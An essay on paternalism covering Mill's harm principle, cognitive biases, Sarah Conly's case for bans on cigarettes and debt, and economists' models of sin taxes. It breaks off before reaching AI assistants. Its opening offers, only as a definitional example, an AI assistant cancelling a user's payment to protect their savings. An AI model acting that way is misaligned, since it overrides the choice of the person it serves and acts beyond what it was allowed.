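# Cognitive bias as an argument for coercive paternalism, and whether it extends to AI assistants

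## What paternalism is and why liberals have opposed it

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Governments do it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or workers pay into a pension. A doctor does it by keeping a grim diagnosis from a patient, and a wife does it by hiding her sleeping pills from a husband she fears may swallow them all. An AI assistant, a program that advises its user and can act for them, would be paternalistic if it cancelled a payment to protect the user's savings. Whether an act is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. A ban on polluting the air is not paternalistic, because it is meant to protect people other than the polluter.

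Philosophers disagree about how much the word "paternalism" covers. The entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and is done only because the person interfering believes it will serve their good. On this account, a warning on a cigarette packet is not paternalistic, since it interferes with nobody's liberty. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, uses a wider definition in *The Storrs Lectures* (2013). He includes any government step that influences people's choices because officials doubt that those choices will promote people's own welfare. The wider sense is more useful here because much of the dispute is over whether steering people is enough or whether the law should stop them.

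### Three distinctions

Arguments about paternalism often go wrong because people run together the method, the state of the choice, and the aim.

Coercive paternalism removes or forbids an option, whatever the person still wants. Libertarian paternalism, a term from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, leaves every option open and steers people with "nudges", which are features of how a choice is presented that predictably change behaviour without ruling anything out or much altering its price. A cafeteria that puts the fruit at eye level is nudging, and so is an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan and lets them leave. Some measures don't fit neatly into either category. In 2012 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, moved to ban the sale of sodas larger than sixteen ounces in certain places, which would have left anyone free to buy two cups. Sunstein therefore prefers a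 scale, from interventions that barely burden the chooser to those that burden them heavily.

Apart from its method, paternalism can be classified by the state of the choice it overrides. Soft paternalism overrides a choice that is uninformed or involuntary, and hard paternalism overrides one that is informed and voluntary. Many writers, Sunstein among them, instead use "hard" and "soft" for the method, so that a prison sentence is hard and a warning is soft. The philosopher Sarah Conly notes both usages in *Against Autonomy* (2013), her book-length defence of coercive paternalism. It is clearer to keep the words for the state of the choice, because coercion can be soft in that sense. Conly gives the example of a friend about to drink antifreeze in the belief that it is a sports drink. Pulling the friend's arm away is force, but the choice it overrides rests on a mistake. Paternalism can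 also be hard without coercion, as when a government steers smokers who know the risks but does not force them to quit.

Means paternalism corrects how people pursue what they already want, while perfectionism promotes aims held to be good whether or not the person shares them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two people about to jump from a window. One thinks he will float to the ground, and the other thinks it important to be spontaneous. A means paternalist may restrain only the first. Sunstein compares means paternalism to a satnav, which takes the destination as given and proposes a route. A satnav that forced the car along the best route would be coercive means paternalism. He also points out that the distinction depends on how a person's end is described. If the end is "for my life to go well", every intervention looks like help with means, and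 if it is "to smoke this cigarette now", every intervention looks like an attack on ends. A means paternalist therefore has to decide how broadly to define a person's aims.

A motorcycle helmet law shows that the three questions are separate. As of April 2026, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets*, 17 US states and the District of Columbia required every rider to wear one, 30 states covered some riders, generally the younger ones, and Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire had no requirement. The method is coercive because the law forbids riding without a helmet. Whether the paternalism is hard or soft depends on whether the rider's choice is informed. Wearing a helmet cuts a rider's risk of dying by 37%, the figure used in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows*. A rider who doesn't know this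 is making an uninformed choice. It is less clear whether a rider who can recite the figure is making an informed one. Conly reports that defenders of the laws say many riders "sort of know" the danger without grasping how likely an injury is or what life after one would be like, and she doubts that anyone has a neutral account of what being informed requires.

Whether a helmet law overrides a rider's means or his ends also depends on the rider. The same law corrects the means of a man who cares most about getting home but leaves his helmet off from habit, and overrules the ends of one who would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safer. *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law* describes opponents of that state's law who argued about both ends and means. They appealed to adult choice and the pleasure of riding without a helmet, which are reasons that statistics cannot refute.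 They also claimed that helmets make spinal injuries more likely, for which medical experts said there was no evidence.

Helmet laws are not always purely paternalistic. Insurers and hospitals in Pennsylvania warned that employers, consumers and health care providers would pay for the extra crashes. Weston (2023), in *Paternalism in Historical Context*, found that arguments about the social cost of road deaths and injuries also carried weight in the British debates over helmets and seatbelts, alongside an open acceptance that some paternalism might be tolerable. A legislator who votes for a helmet law to spare the public that cost is preventing harm to others and does not need a paternalistic justification.

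### Mill's harm principle

Richard Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) describes two liberal arguments against paternalism. The first is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than refusing it outright. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, even when it benefits the person. Kantians take this second argument furthest. They hold that preventing adults from making their own decisions, even mistaken ones, treats them merely as means to their own good.

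John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the most influential statement of the liberal position, defends liberty by its consequences. Mill explicitly declined to argue from abstract right and made utility the ultimate standard, in a broad sense that includes people's long-term interest in their own development. His harm principle holds that nobody may use power over competent adults against their will except to prevent harm to others. Their own good, whether physical or moral, does not justify it. Others may argue with them, plead with them or avoid their company, but may not compel or punish them. Mill meant this to bind private persons and public opinion as well as the state.

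Mill gave two main grounds. One is that even the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing their own feelings and situation than anyone else, and cares more about the outcome. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and even true ones are as likely as not to fit the particular case badly. Mill drew from this what he called the strongest argument against public interference in personal conduct, which is that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place, because majorities tend to judge by their own tastes.

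*Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, a 2024 paper, reduces Mill's case to the danger that states will abuse their power and the danger that they will misjudge what is good for others. That summary leaves out his argument that choosing develops a person's faculties, to which he gave a whole chapter. Mill thought that judgement, foresight and self-control, like muscles, grow only with use. Someone who lets others pick a plan of life for him needs no faculty except the "ape-like one of imitation". Mill conceded that a person might be steered along a good path and kept from harm without ever using these powers, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. The argument from misjudgement fails wherever an outsider really does know better, but the argument from development still applies there, though a critic can question how far it covers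 fatal mistakes, since the person does not survive to learn from them.

Mill did not apply his principle to children or to what he called backward states of society, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it improved the people. Few liberals would now defend the second exception. He also thought the law was right not to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller gives up the very liberty that is the reason for leaving his choices alone. But he opposed taxing alcohol only to make it harder to get, since he thought such a tax differed from prohibition only in degree.

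Mill's best-known exception concerns a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man does not want to end up in the water. In the terms above, the intervention is soft but uses coercion, and it serves the man's own aim. If the bridge is merely dangerous, so that the man might get across, Mill holds that only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, and others should warn him and then let him go. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even after the warning.

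Mill qualified his rule about warnings. Others may use force even when the danger is uncertain if the person is a child, or delirious, or "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting properly. Mill plainly meant this exception to be narrow, but if ordinary, sober adults reason badly in ways they cannot help, it may cover many more people than he supposed.

### Cognitive biases and the three camps

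A cognitive bias is a predictable error in judgement or choice. Three of them come up constantly in this debate.

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to make choices they would have rejected in advance and later regret. The usual example is a worker who intends to save for retirement but puts off joining the plan month after month. Optimism bias is the tendency to rate one's own prospects better than the evidence warrants. In a study Sunstein cites, smokers did not underestimate the risks that smokers in general face, but they believed their own risk was lower than the average smoker's. Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, even when something better is easily available. It is the main reason automatic enrolment raises pension saving even though anyone can opt out.

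The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did much to found this line of research. They found, for instance, that people judge how probable an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. People are also more likely to accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, though the two statements are equivalent. Thaler applied such findings to economics in his work on self-control and why people fail to save. Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering each of eighty misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, and then told them the average risk for people like them. Participants revised their estimates more readily when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse.

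This evidence casts doubt on whether people use what they know about their own feelings and circumstances well, but it doesn't show that outsiders know those things better. It also weakens Mill's complaint about general presumptions, because if most people misjudge a risk in the same direction, a general presumption is what an outsider needs to see the mistake. Sharot's result suggests that Mill's preferred remedy, a warning, will work worst on the people who most need it. Sunstein concluded that, so far as Mill's view neglects these errors, it "points in exactly the wrong direction". But he called some of the research highly preliminary and accepted that officials are prone to the same biases as everyone else. The evidence also leaves Mill's argument from development largely intact, because people who err predictably may still need to make choices to get better at choosing.

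Scholars who accept much the same evidence have drawn opposite conclusions from it. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein 2026) sorts them into three camps. One camp, the coercive paternalists, holds that the findings undermine the harm principle and greatly strengthen the case for mandates and bans. Sunstein's separate essay for general readers, *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, places Conly in this camp, along with the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes. Conly starts from how badly people reason about the means to their ends, and she and her allies accuse advocates of nudging of documenting human error and then backing away from its implications.

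Libertarian paternalists, including Thaler and Sunstein, think the evidence supports nudges such as warnings, reminders and well-chosen defaults, and that someone who rejects a nudge may have a good reason. Antipaternalists such as Ralph Hertwig, Riccardo Rebonato and Mario Rizzo would go no further than "boosts", which improve people's general ability to decide, for example by teaching them statistics. Some of them deny that the supposed mistakes are mistakes, since perhaps people who eat fudge simply like it. Sunstein treats these positions more as leanings than as strict doctrines, and he supports compulsory seatbelts despite being a libertarian paternalist.

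Sunstein thinks each camp can be right in some settings, and he uses welfare to decide which. He thinks nudges often do better than coercion where people's wants and needs differ, and that the case for coercion is stronger where all or most people err. Antipaternalism makes good sense where people differ, are adequately informed and are unbiased. A utilitarian like Mill could accept this test if welfare included the growth of a person's faculties. Those who oppose paternalism because it violates a right of autonomy could not, since they hold that a ban that made everyone better off might still wrong the people it bound.

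## Sarah Conly's argument, premise by premise

Sunstein thinks the case for coercion is strongest where nearly everyone makes the same mistake. Conly thinks such mistakes are common and that governments should act to prevent them. She supports laws that would ban cigarettes and trans fats, shrink restaurant portions, raise compulsory saving and limit how much people can borrow. Her argument has five premises.

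1. People have aims of their own, and their lives go better when they achieve them.
2. People often choose bad means to their aims, and their errors are predictable.
3. Information does not cure these errors, and nudges leave the bad option open.
4. Liberty of choice matters largely because people choose competently, so it matters less where they don't.
5. Coercion can prevent some of these errors and do more good than harm.

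Therefore the law may stop people from making such choices, and sometimes it has a duty to.

The conclusion follows only if "harm" in the last premise covers everything bad about coercing someone, including any violation of a right to autonomy.

Conly gives this power to an elected legislature. She thinks private people interfering in one another's lives would be chaotic and inefficient. She also doesn't want a class of experts ruling over the foolish, since clever and educated people make the same errors. She cares instead about the situation people are in when they make a rule. People shop better from a list they wrote at home than when they stand hungry at a bakery counter. Similarly, she wants citizens to make laws while they are away from temptation, so that the laws bind them when they face it.

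### The antifreeze case

Conly adds to the case of the friend with the antifreeze that he refuses to believe her when she tells him what is in the glass, and she still pulls his arm away. Each premise needs hardly any argument here. He wants to quench his thirst and go on living, and he is wrong about how to do it. Telling him has failed, and moving the glass a little further off would leave him free to reach for it. His decision deserves little deference because he doesn't know what he is deciding. Pulling his arm away makes him briefly indignant and saves his life. Conly believes that "situations abound which are, in essence, the same".

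Smoking is her main example, and it differs from the antifreeze case. Conly says the friend would put the glass down if he accepted the facts, but a smoker has usually accepted them already. He has heard about cancer at school and can read about it on the packet. Conly thinks he fails to apply what he knows to himself, and she draws on the philosopher Robert Goodin to explain how. The smoker discounts harm that lies years away. He reasons that the next cigarette will be harmless because the last one seemed to be, and he decides that smoking can't be very dangerous because he is already doing it.

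The harm from smoking also builds up slowly. Conly observes that nobody would eat a burger that was sure to cause an immediate heart attack, and that even a devoted smoker would refuse a cigarette that would kill him after the last puff. People find it easier to dismiss the damage from a long series of burgers or cigarettes, none of them fatal alone. She infers that the fault lies in how people think about gradual harm and not in weak wills. But the danger of the fatal cigarette is far greater than that of an ordinary one, as well as more vivid. A perfect reasoner who liked smoking would refuse the fatal cigarette and might still accept a slightly higher risk of dying at seventy, so the comparison can't show that the smoker has made a mistake. Regret is better evidence. Conly says that smokers typically wish they had never started, but she treats this as a safe assumption and doesn't argue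 for it.

The friend's case differs from a smoking ban in two further ways that matter for the law. The friend loses nothing he wants when someone takes the glass away, whereas a smoker loses a pleasure or at least relief from a craving. The person who grabs the friend's arm can also see that this particular man is making a mistake, but a ban stops everyone, including any smoker who has weighed the odds and prefers a shorter life with cigarettes.

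Prescription drugs are a closer parallel, and Conly relies on them heavily. A patient who has had time to read up on his symptoms, and may even have diagnosed himself correctly, still can't buy the drug until a doctor agrees. Few people object to this. But a doctor assesses each patient and can approve the drug for those it would help, whereas a cigarette ban makes no exception for smokers whose choice does suit their aims.

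### Why she rejects warnings and nudges

Conly gives two replies to the suggestion that people should simply learn to choose better. First, even someone who has studied cognitive biases must still notice when one is at work, and feeling certain is no guide, because people feel surest of what is familiar and of what those around them believe. Second, people can't just give up the mental shortcuts that cause the trouble, because those shortcuts are also useful. If Fred eats a red mushroom and collapses frothing at the mouth, it is sensible to avoid all red mushrooms, though the same habit of generalizing produces stereotypes.

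Her other answer is that experience often fails to correct people's mistakes. It often comes too late, as when a smoker learns his lesson from a diagnosis of lung cancer. Where people do get another chance, many repeat the mistake. They buy a lottery ticket every week, or procrastinate for years while knowing that it doesn't work. They also learn little from other people's experience. Conly's example is the couple at the altar who know that half of marriages end in divorce but don't believe those odds apply to their own.

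All this supports the claim that information leaves many errors uncorrected. It doesn't show that information achieves little, and Conly acknowledges that a smaller share of Americans smoked when she was writing than before they learned that smoking causes cancer. Information can leave many errors uncorrected and still be better than the alternatives, so the premise that it fails doesn't support a ban until someone compares the two.

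The first of Conly's two complaints about nudges is that they are manipulative. A default pension, for example, relies on employees' inertia rather than their judgement. She doesn't think this manipulation is wrong, but she thinks it removes a liberal's main reason for preferring nudges to force, since both assume that people can't choose well unaided.

Her second complaint is that many people who ignore nudges do so because they have stronger cravings or wilder convictions than everyone else, rather than good reasons. Some of the diners who pass the fruit to get the pork rinds have thought about it and prefer the pork rinds. Others want to live long lives but can't stop eating fat and salt after years of doing so.

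This is a good point about who opts out, but it can't settle the question without an estimate of how many of them are mistaken. Suppose that 100 workers reject a pension plan, 80 of them by mistake and 20 for good reasons. Making the plan compulsory helps the 80 and hurts the 20. Ignoring enforcement costs, it does more good than harm if the average loss to the 20 is less than four times the average gain to the 80. If only 20 are mistaken, their average gain must be more than four times the average loss to the other 80. Conly gives reasons to expect many mistaken people among those who opt out, but she doesn't estimate their number.

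### What liberty is worth when people choose badly

In *Why Paternalism is Justified*, a short piece for her publisher's blog, Conly (2013) blames the dislike of paternalism on a false picture of human nature in which clear thinking is the normal state. In that picture, a person's action either reflects his goals or shows that he gave in to temptation and has himself to blame, and neither case calls for interference. The research on bias adds a third possibility, that he acts against his own goals because of a natural weakness in judgement that trying harder would not remove.

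Conly concludes that respect for autonomy, meaning a person's freedom to act on his own decisions, is less well justified than philosophers have supposed. She accepts that people usually manage their affairs, but thinks that leaving them to ruin themselves for that reason is as absurd as letting a strong swimmer drown in the English Channel because she usually swims well.

The premise is weaker than the analogy suggests, because a drowning swimmer wants help and a smoker may not want a ban. Competence is also only one reason to value liberty. Conly accepts that choosing for oneself is often the most efficient way to get what one wants, and that it can bring satisfaction and self-respect, but she thinks other benefits may outweigh these. She treats freedom itself the same way. She accepts that people want to be free, but argues that taking away some freedom now may leave them with more later.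 That is plausible for someone on the way to bankruptcy, who will have few choices afterwards. It is less plausible for limits on restaurant portions, where the diner gives up a little freedom to gain health.

Evidence of bias can lower the value of liberty only to the extent that this value depends on people choosing well. Conly therefore needs separate replies to Mill's argument that people develop by making their own choices and to the claim that they have a right to autonomy. Even if a policy serves people's own ends, it still reduces their freedom. *Justifying Paternalism*, a notice of the book in the religious magazine First Things, finds it implausible that people keep their freedom, or even gain some, when they choose the ends and the law compels the means.

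### The continuity argument

People who accept seat-belt laws and prescription requirements usually want a line that rules out most other paternalism. Conly argues that each proposed line is blurred. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg allowed interference only with involuntary choices, but he counted so many muddled choices as involuntary that his rule permits a great deal of interference. Another line separates competent people from incompetent ones, but competent people sometimes think just as incompetent people do. A third depends on how grave and immediate the harm is. But dying slowly from a carcinogen is no better than dying suddenly in a car crash, and those who favour this line haven't said whether the harm must be as grave as death, brain damage or paralysis.

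As with the helmet laws, she finds no clear line between informed and uninformed choices, or between methods of interference. A cigarette tax so high that nobody can afford to smoke has the same effect as a ban. In a later article, *Moral Paternalism*, Conly (2018) says an incentive becomes coercive once it is so strong that no reasonable person would resist it. Because there are no natural boundaries, she argues, we can decide where paternalism should stop only by comparing costs and benefits. On her view, people who accept seat-belt laws but oppose paternalism in general are already making that comparison without admitting it.

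Conly is right that the lines are blurred, but it doesn't follow that they mark no important difference. She relies on such differences herself. When critics complain that paternalism treats adults like children, she answers that adults are more prudent than children only by degree, but that the difference is still real. She also rejects Goodin's argument that biased smokers don't smoke voluntarily, which would make a ban soft paternalism and much easier to defend. She replies that smokers can wait until they have left the building or got off the plane, so they smoke voluntarily in the ordinary sense, and a ban would override a voluntary choice. She could not say this if blurred lines made it impossible to tell voluntary acts from involuntary ones.

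A critic can accept that there is no sharp line and still hold that the better informed and more deliberate a choice is, the stronger the reason to leave it alone. Conly could weigh that reason against the benefits of interfering. But someone would then have to say how much weight it deserves, and the lack of a sharp line doesn't help settle that.

A tax is comparable to a ban only when it is so high that nobody buys the product. Below that level, the people who most want the product, or can best afford it, go on buying it. Conly's own objections to taxes depend on this difference. A smoker who pays $9 a packet, or $3,285 a year at a packet a day, is still smoking. A soda tax high enough to work would stop the poor from buying soda but not the rich.

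The continuity argument does shift the burden of proof. Anyone who accepts prescription requirements and seat belt laws but rejects a cigarette ban has to explain the difference, and custom is not enough. They could point out that a doctor can approve a patient's use of a prescription drug, or that a ban would deprive smokers of a pleasure, though Conly would say that these are harms and benefits to be weighed.

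Conly concludes that no choice is off limits in principle, but she argues that the state should still stay out of marriage and careers. Nobody can predict which couples will last, and people value looking for a partner even when the search goes wrong. Career success is also hard to predict. For example, twelve publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. These reasons protect people's most personal choices only while prediction stays poor and people still value the search. Conly accepts that the importance of romance has changed before and could change again. Someone who believes in a right to choose a spouse will think this protection too weak.

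### Her conditions for a justified law

Conly sets four conditions for a coercive law. First, it must prevent something that defeats people's actual long-term ends, not the ends a legislator would like them to have. She can't understand why anyone collects license plates, for example, but she would leave the collectors alone. Second, the law must both reduce the activity and achieve the purpose behind reducing it. A ban on cupcakes would fail if it only drove people to layer cake. Third, its benefits must exceed its costs, psychological as well as material. Fourth, it must be the most efficient way to prevent the activity, meaning the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the most.

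Conly's efficiency condition can permit coercion even when a gentler measure would fully achieve the goal, for instance because people would rather have an option removed than hear constant advice against it. She grants that coercion usually feels more intrusive and that this counts against it, but only as one drawback among several. She therefore rejects the last-resort rule once proposed by Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher of paternalism, under which society must use an alternative that achieves the goal without restricting liberty if one exists, even at great expense.

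The conditions rule out some bans. In 2010 New York City asked for permission to stop people from buying soda with food stamps, the federal benefit that helps poor Americans buy food. Conly doubts that this would have reduced soda drinking much, since soda is cheap enough to buy with cash, and she worries that it would have implied that poor people don't deserve small pleasures. She also hesitates to ban soda for everyone because people enjoy it so much. The city's ban on trans fats in restaurants easily meets the conditions, because nobody has a particular taste for trans fats and pastries made with other fats are just as good.

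### A cap on personal debt

Conly opens the book with a list of proposals that includes limiting how much people can borrow. When she argues for this proposal, she discusses a cap on the interest that lenders may charge. The two are linked because high rates make risky borrowers profitable. In 1978, a Supreme Court decision let American banks charge customers in other states the rates that the banks' home states allowed. Lenders then had reason to seek out people who were unlikely to repay, and those people, prone to wishful thinking, borrowed.

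The proposal meets her condition about people's own ends fairly well, since hardly anyone wants to go bankrupt. To support the claim that a cap would work, she cites Kevin Leicht's study of families who went bankrupt in 2007. He concluded that they would have owed much less under the credit rules of the 1970s. This is evidence that stricter rules reduce debt, but it doesn't show that the families would have been better off, because a loan can also help a household get through unemployment.

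Conly finds it plausible that a cap would do more good than harm but says she doesn't know the net effect. Lower interest rates would make it harder for some people to buy a house or pay for other things they need for the lives they want. She is also unsure whether coercion is the most efficient method here. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was new when she wrote, had started to make lenders explain their terms clearly, and she thought this might be enough. By her own conditions, the case for capping debt is therefore unproven, and she claims only that governments should be open to it.

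A direct cap on each person's borrowing would be harder still to justify. Conly points out that someone, or some computer, would have to know how much everyone owed. The legislature would also need one rule for people with very different prospects. Her example of a choice the law might prevent is a mortgage that takes half of the borrower's income. Such a mortgage could ruin a man close to retirement but suit a trainee surgeon whose pay is about to triple. Debt is often a sensible means to other aims, and a cap that ignored this would cause the kind of failure it was supposed to prevent.

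### A ban on cigarettes

Cigarettes are a better candidate. Smoking threatens health and long life, which nearly everyone wants both as ends and as means to their other goals. Conly adds that the Food and Drug Administration would never approve cigarettes if a company invented them today.

She expects a ban to work better than Prohibition did because most people accept that smoking is dangerous, whereas many Americans had drunk for years without ill effects and thought Prohibition pointless. She admits there would be a black market at first but doubts that it would long outlive the present generation of smokers. Yet she also mentions heroin, which dealers still sell although almost everyone agrees it is harmful, so general agreement that a drug is dangerous evidently doesn't end the trade in it.

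A ban would take away smokers' enjoyment, but Conly argues that most of it is relief from a craving that smoking itself created. The relief of having someone step off your foot is no reason to have them stand on it. The argument is persuasive for people who haven't started smoking, but current smokers would suffer under a ban. Conly concedes that some older smokers might lose more than they gained because their health is already damaged beyond repair. A ban that applied only to people too young to have started would avoid most of that harm, though shops would have to treat adults differently based on their year of birth.

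Conly's remaining condition is efficiency. She thought gentler methods had done what they could, because about 20% of American adults still smoked even though schools had taught the dangers, governments had taxed cigarettes heavily, and smokers had to go outside to smoke. She thought even a rate of 10%, which she called "not even on the horizon", would be too high, so she proposed trying a ban and changing the law again if it failed.

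Conly was wrong that persuasion, price and inconvenience could reduce smoking no further. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose data on smoking she cites, estimated that 11.5% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 2021. The rate had dropped by about two-fifths without a ban. Some of the fall may reflect smokers who moved to e-cigarettes. Coercion also played a part, since Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019, which is coercive towards adults aged 18 to 20.

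This weakens her case for a ban without refuting it. Suppose a ban would bring smoking down to 3%. It would deserve credit for a drop of 17 percentage points if the rate would otherwise have stayed at 20%, but only 8.5 points if the rate had already fallen to 11.5%, and less if it would have kept falling anyway. The ban would also be less of a burden, because fewer people would have to give up cigarettes, although those who still smoke may be the most heavily addicted. Conly could point out that gentler methods are slow, and that an earlier ban would have stopped some people from taking up smoking during those years.

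In her 2018 article, Conly still uses a cigarette ban as her example of coercion, but she extends her argument to say that governments may also help people live up to their moral values. She thinks someone who cares about global warming but keeps buying fuel-inefficient cars is failing by his own standards, much as a smoker who wants to be healthy does. She limits this to values that people already hold and to interventions that pass a cost-benefit analysis.

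In 2025 Conly gave an interview to Surprising Ethics, a philosophy podcast that William Gildea of McGill University launched that September. According to Gildea's summary in *Should the state ban smoking, restrict calories, and stop us harming ourselves*, she holds that people are so reliably bad at certain decisions that governments should make many bad choices, including smoking, illegal for people's own good. She was therefore still calling for a ban long after the smoking rate had fallen well below the 20% she started from, and she can no longer defend it by arguing that everything else has failed.

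## The economic argument for removing options

Conly's conditions require a law to do more good than harm, but she rarely puts numbers on either. Economists who accept much the same evidence of bias have built models to estimate both. They argue that people's mistakes about their own lives can justify interference in much the same way as pollution does, but that a ban is often a poor way to interfere.

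### Costs that fall on a later self

The standard model of present bias uses a number, β (beta), to measure how much weight a person gives to the future when a pleasure is available now. Someone with a β of 1 has no bias, and a lower β means the future counts for less. *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) applies a simple version of the model to potato chips, which give pleasure at once and do damage later. When the chips are within reach, the buyer multiplies every later cost by β.

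Suppose a pleasure is worth 10 now and will cost 12 later, counting both money and health. A person with a β of 0.7 weighs the later cost at only 8.4, so they take the pleasure. A week earlier, the same person would have turned it down, because the pleasure and the cost were both in the future and β reduced them to 7 and 8.4. By that earlier standard, taking the pleasure was a loss, equal to 2 before discounting.

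Economists call the neglected cost an internality, by analogy with an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others and ignores, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. The person in the example ignores 3.6 of the cost of 12 that their future self will bear.

The bias causes a mistake only when the pleasure is worth between 8.4 and 12. Above 12, the pleasure exceeds its full cost, and the person would want it both a week ahead and on the spot. Even a biased person would refuse a pleasure worth less than 8.4. The model treats people's advance judgement as the correct one, which critics dispute.

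### Taxing the mistake

A tax can make people act as if they had counted the full cost. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that people feel a tax as a later cost, since money spent today can't be spent tomorrow. If everyone had the same bias, a tax of (1 − β)/β times the full cost would correct it exactly. In the example, that is 0.3/0.7 × 12, or about 5.14. The tax raises the later cost to 17.14, which the buyer feels as 12, so they buy only when the pleasure is worth more than 12. The government returns the revenue, for instance by cutting income tax, so consumers as a group lose no money.

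Some buyers have no bias, however, and the tax discourages them from buying something they were right to want. O'Donoghue and Rabin's main result is that a small tax still does more good than harm. Suppose the tax is 0.1. The only unbiased people who stop buying are those who valued the pleasure at between 12 and 12.1, so none of them loses more than 0.1 by stopping. The biased people who stop are those who valued it at about 8.4, and each avoids a loss of about 3.6.

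How high the tax should go depends on how many people are biased and how badly. If a share φ of the population has a bias of β, everyone else has none, and the value people put on the pleasure is evenly spread, the best tax is

t* = φβ(1 − β) / (1 − φ + φβ²) × (full cost).

The formula gives a tax of 14.9% of the price when the health cost is twice the price, half the population is biased and β is 0.9. If only a fifth are biased, the tax is 5.6%. These figures are O'Donoghue and Rabin's illustrations, not estimates, but they show that a fairly mild bias in a minority of people can justify a noticeable tax.

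Unbiased people may even benefit from the tax, because biased people buy more chips and so pay more of it, while everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. In the model, a small tax can make both groups better off on average as long as β is greater than 1 − φ, which holds easily when half the population has a β of 0.9.

Sugary drinks are the best-known application. In an overview of soda taxes, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky conclude that the taxes raise welfare and that the best nationwide rate may be higher than the one cent per ounce most common in American cities. They calculate that the best federal rate is between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce.

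Part of such a tax can be justified without paternalism. In a newspaper article, *Cigarette tax saved millions of lives. A soda tax could too*, the same economists estimate that drinking a 12-ounce soda puts about 10 cents of health costs on other people through public and private insurance, or about 0.8 cents per ounce. Someone who rejects paternalism could therefore accept most of a tax of one cent per ounce. Only the part above 0.8 cents depends on the claim that drinkers harm themselves by mistake. At 2.1 cents per ounce, more than half the tax depends on that claim.

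The article also reports that consumption of sugary drinks in Berkeley dropped by more than 20% after the city began taxing them in 2014. This is evidence that a tax changes what people drink, but it doesn't show whether the people who cut back had been making a mistake.

### The asymmetric test

Any policy that helps people who err may hurt people who don't. Colin Camerer and four other scholars proposed a way of handling this in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They called a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who make errors and does little or no harm to those who are fully rational. A few days in which a buyer may cancel a purchase would be an example, since someone who really wants the goods can simply keep them. Their reasoning amounts to a sum that can be worked out for any policy:

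pG − (1 − p)L − K

Here p is the share of people in error, G is their average gain from the policy, L is the average loss to everyone else, and K is the cost per person of running it. The policy does more good than harm if the total is above zero. The earlier comparison of 80 workers who reject a pension by mistake with 20 who have good reasons used the same sum, with K set to zero.

Suppose that 70% of a product's buyers are biased and get pleasure worth 10 from it, while the other 30% are unbiased and get pleasure worth 15. The product costs everyone 12, and any policy costs 0.2 per buyer to run. A ban makes each biased buyer better off by 2 and each unbiased buyer worse off by 3, so the net gain per buyer is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 − 0.2, or 0.3. The ban is therefore better than doing nothing, but it would be worse if fewer than 64% of buyers were biased.

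A tax of 2.5 does much better. It raises the later cost to 14.5, which the biased buyers feel as 10.15, so they stop buying. The unbiased buyers continue because their benefit of 15 still exceeds the cost. The biased buyers gain as much as they would from a ban, and the unbiased buyers lose nothing because the government returns the revenue, so the total gain is 1.2.

The tax loses its advantage if the bias is stronger. With a β of 0.5, the biased buyers feel the original cost of 12 as only 6, so it takes a tax of more than 8 to stop them, while a tax of 3 stops the unbiased buyers. A tax between those two figures stops only the people who were choosing well, which is worse than doing nothing. A tax above 8 stops everyone, just as a ban would. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly suggest that if the people who consume too much of an addictive good are also the ones who ignore prices, it might conceivably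 be best to subsidize the good.

They also suggest that, in cases like this, the government could charge a very high tax but sell, in advance and for as little as one cent, a licence that exempts the holder from it. Present bias doesn't distort a decision about next week, so the biased buyers would see that 12 is more than 10 and not buy the licence. When the moment came, the high tax would keep them from giving in. The unbiased buyers would get the licence and go on as before.

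| Policy | Net gain per buyer if β is 0.7 | Net gain per buyer if β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tax of 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Tax of 5 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Tax of 9, with a one-cent licence sold in advance | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The licence works perfectly here only because buyers know exactly how much they will enjoy the product. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that real people don't, and that someone who buys a licence on a day of strong craving may overindulge on other days. The licence also fails if the buyer's error isn't present bias. Someone who expects only half the actual harm will believe this a week ahead just as they do on the day, and will buy the licence.

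On this reasoning, a ban is most likely to be the best policy when few people have a good reason to want the product, when people who choose it by mistake don't respond to prices, and when they would make the same mistake if they chose in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that bans are "rarely optimal". Conly can't dismiss this view as a libertarian prejudice, because it comes from weighing costs and benefits, as her own efficiency condition requires.

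### Whether nudgers stop short of their own conclusions

Some legal scholars think behavioural economists have not done this comparison honestly. NYU Law's *Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that behavioral economics' nudge approach makes ineffective policy* traces the criticism to a lunch in late 2012. Bubb, who had been working in the White House regulatory office that Sunstein had recently left, told Pildes that he was not a fan of nudging. Pildes suspected that the approach was popular because it bridged political differences, not because social science supported it.

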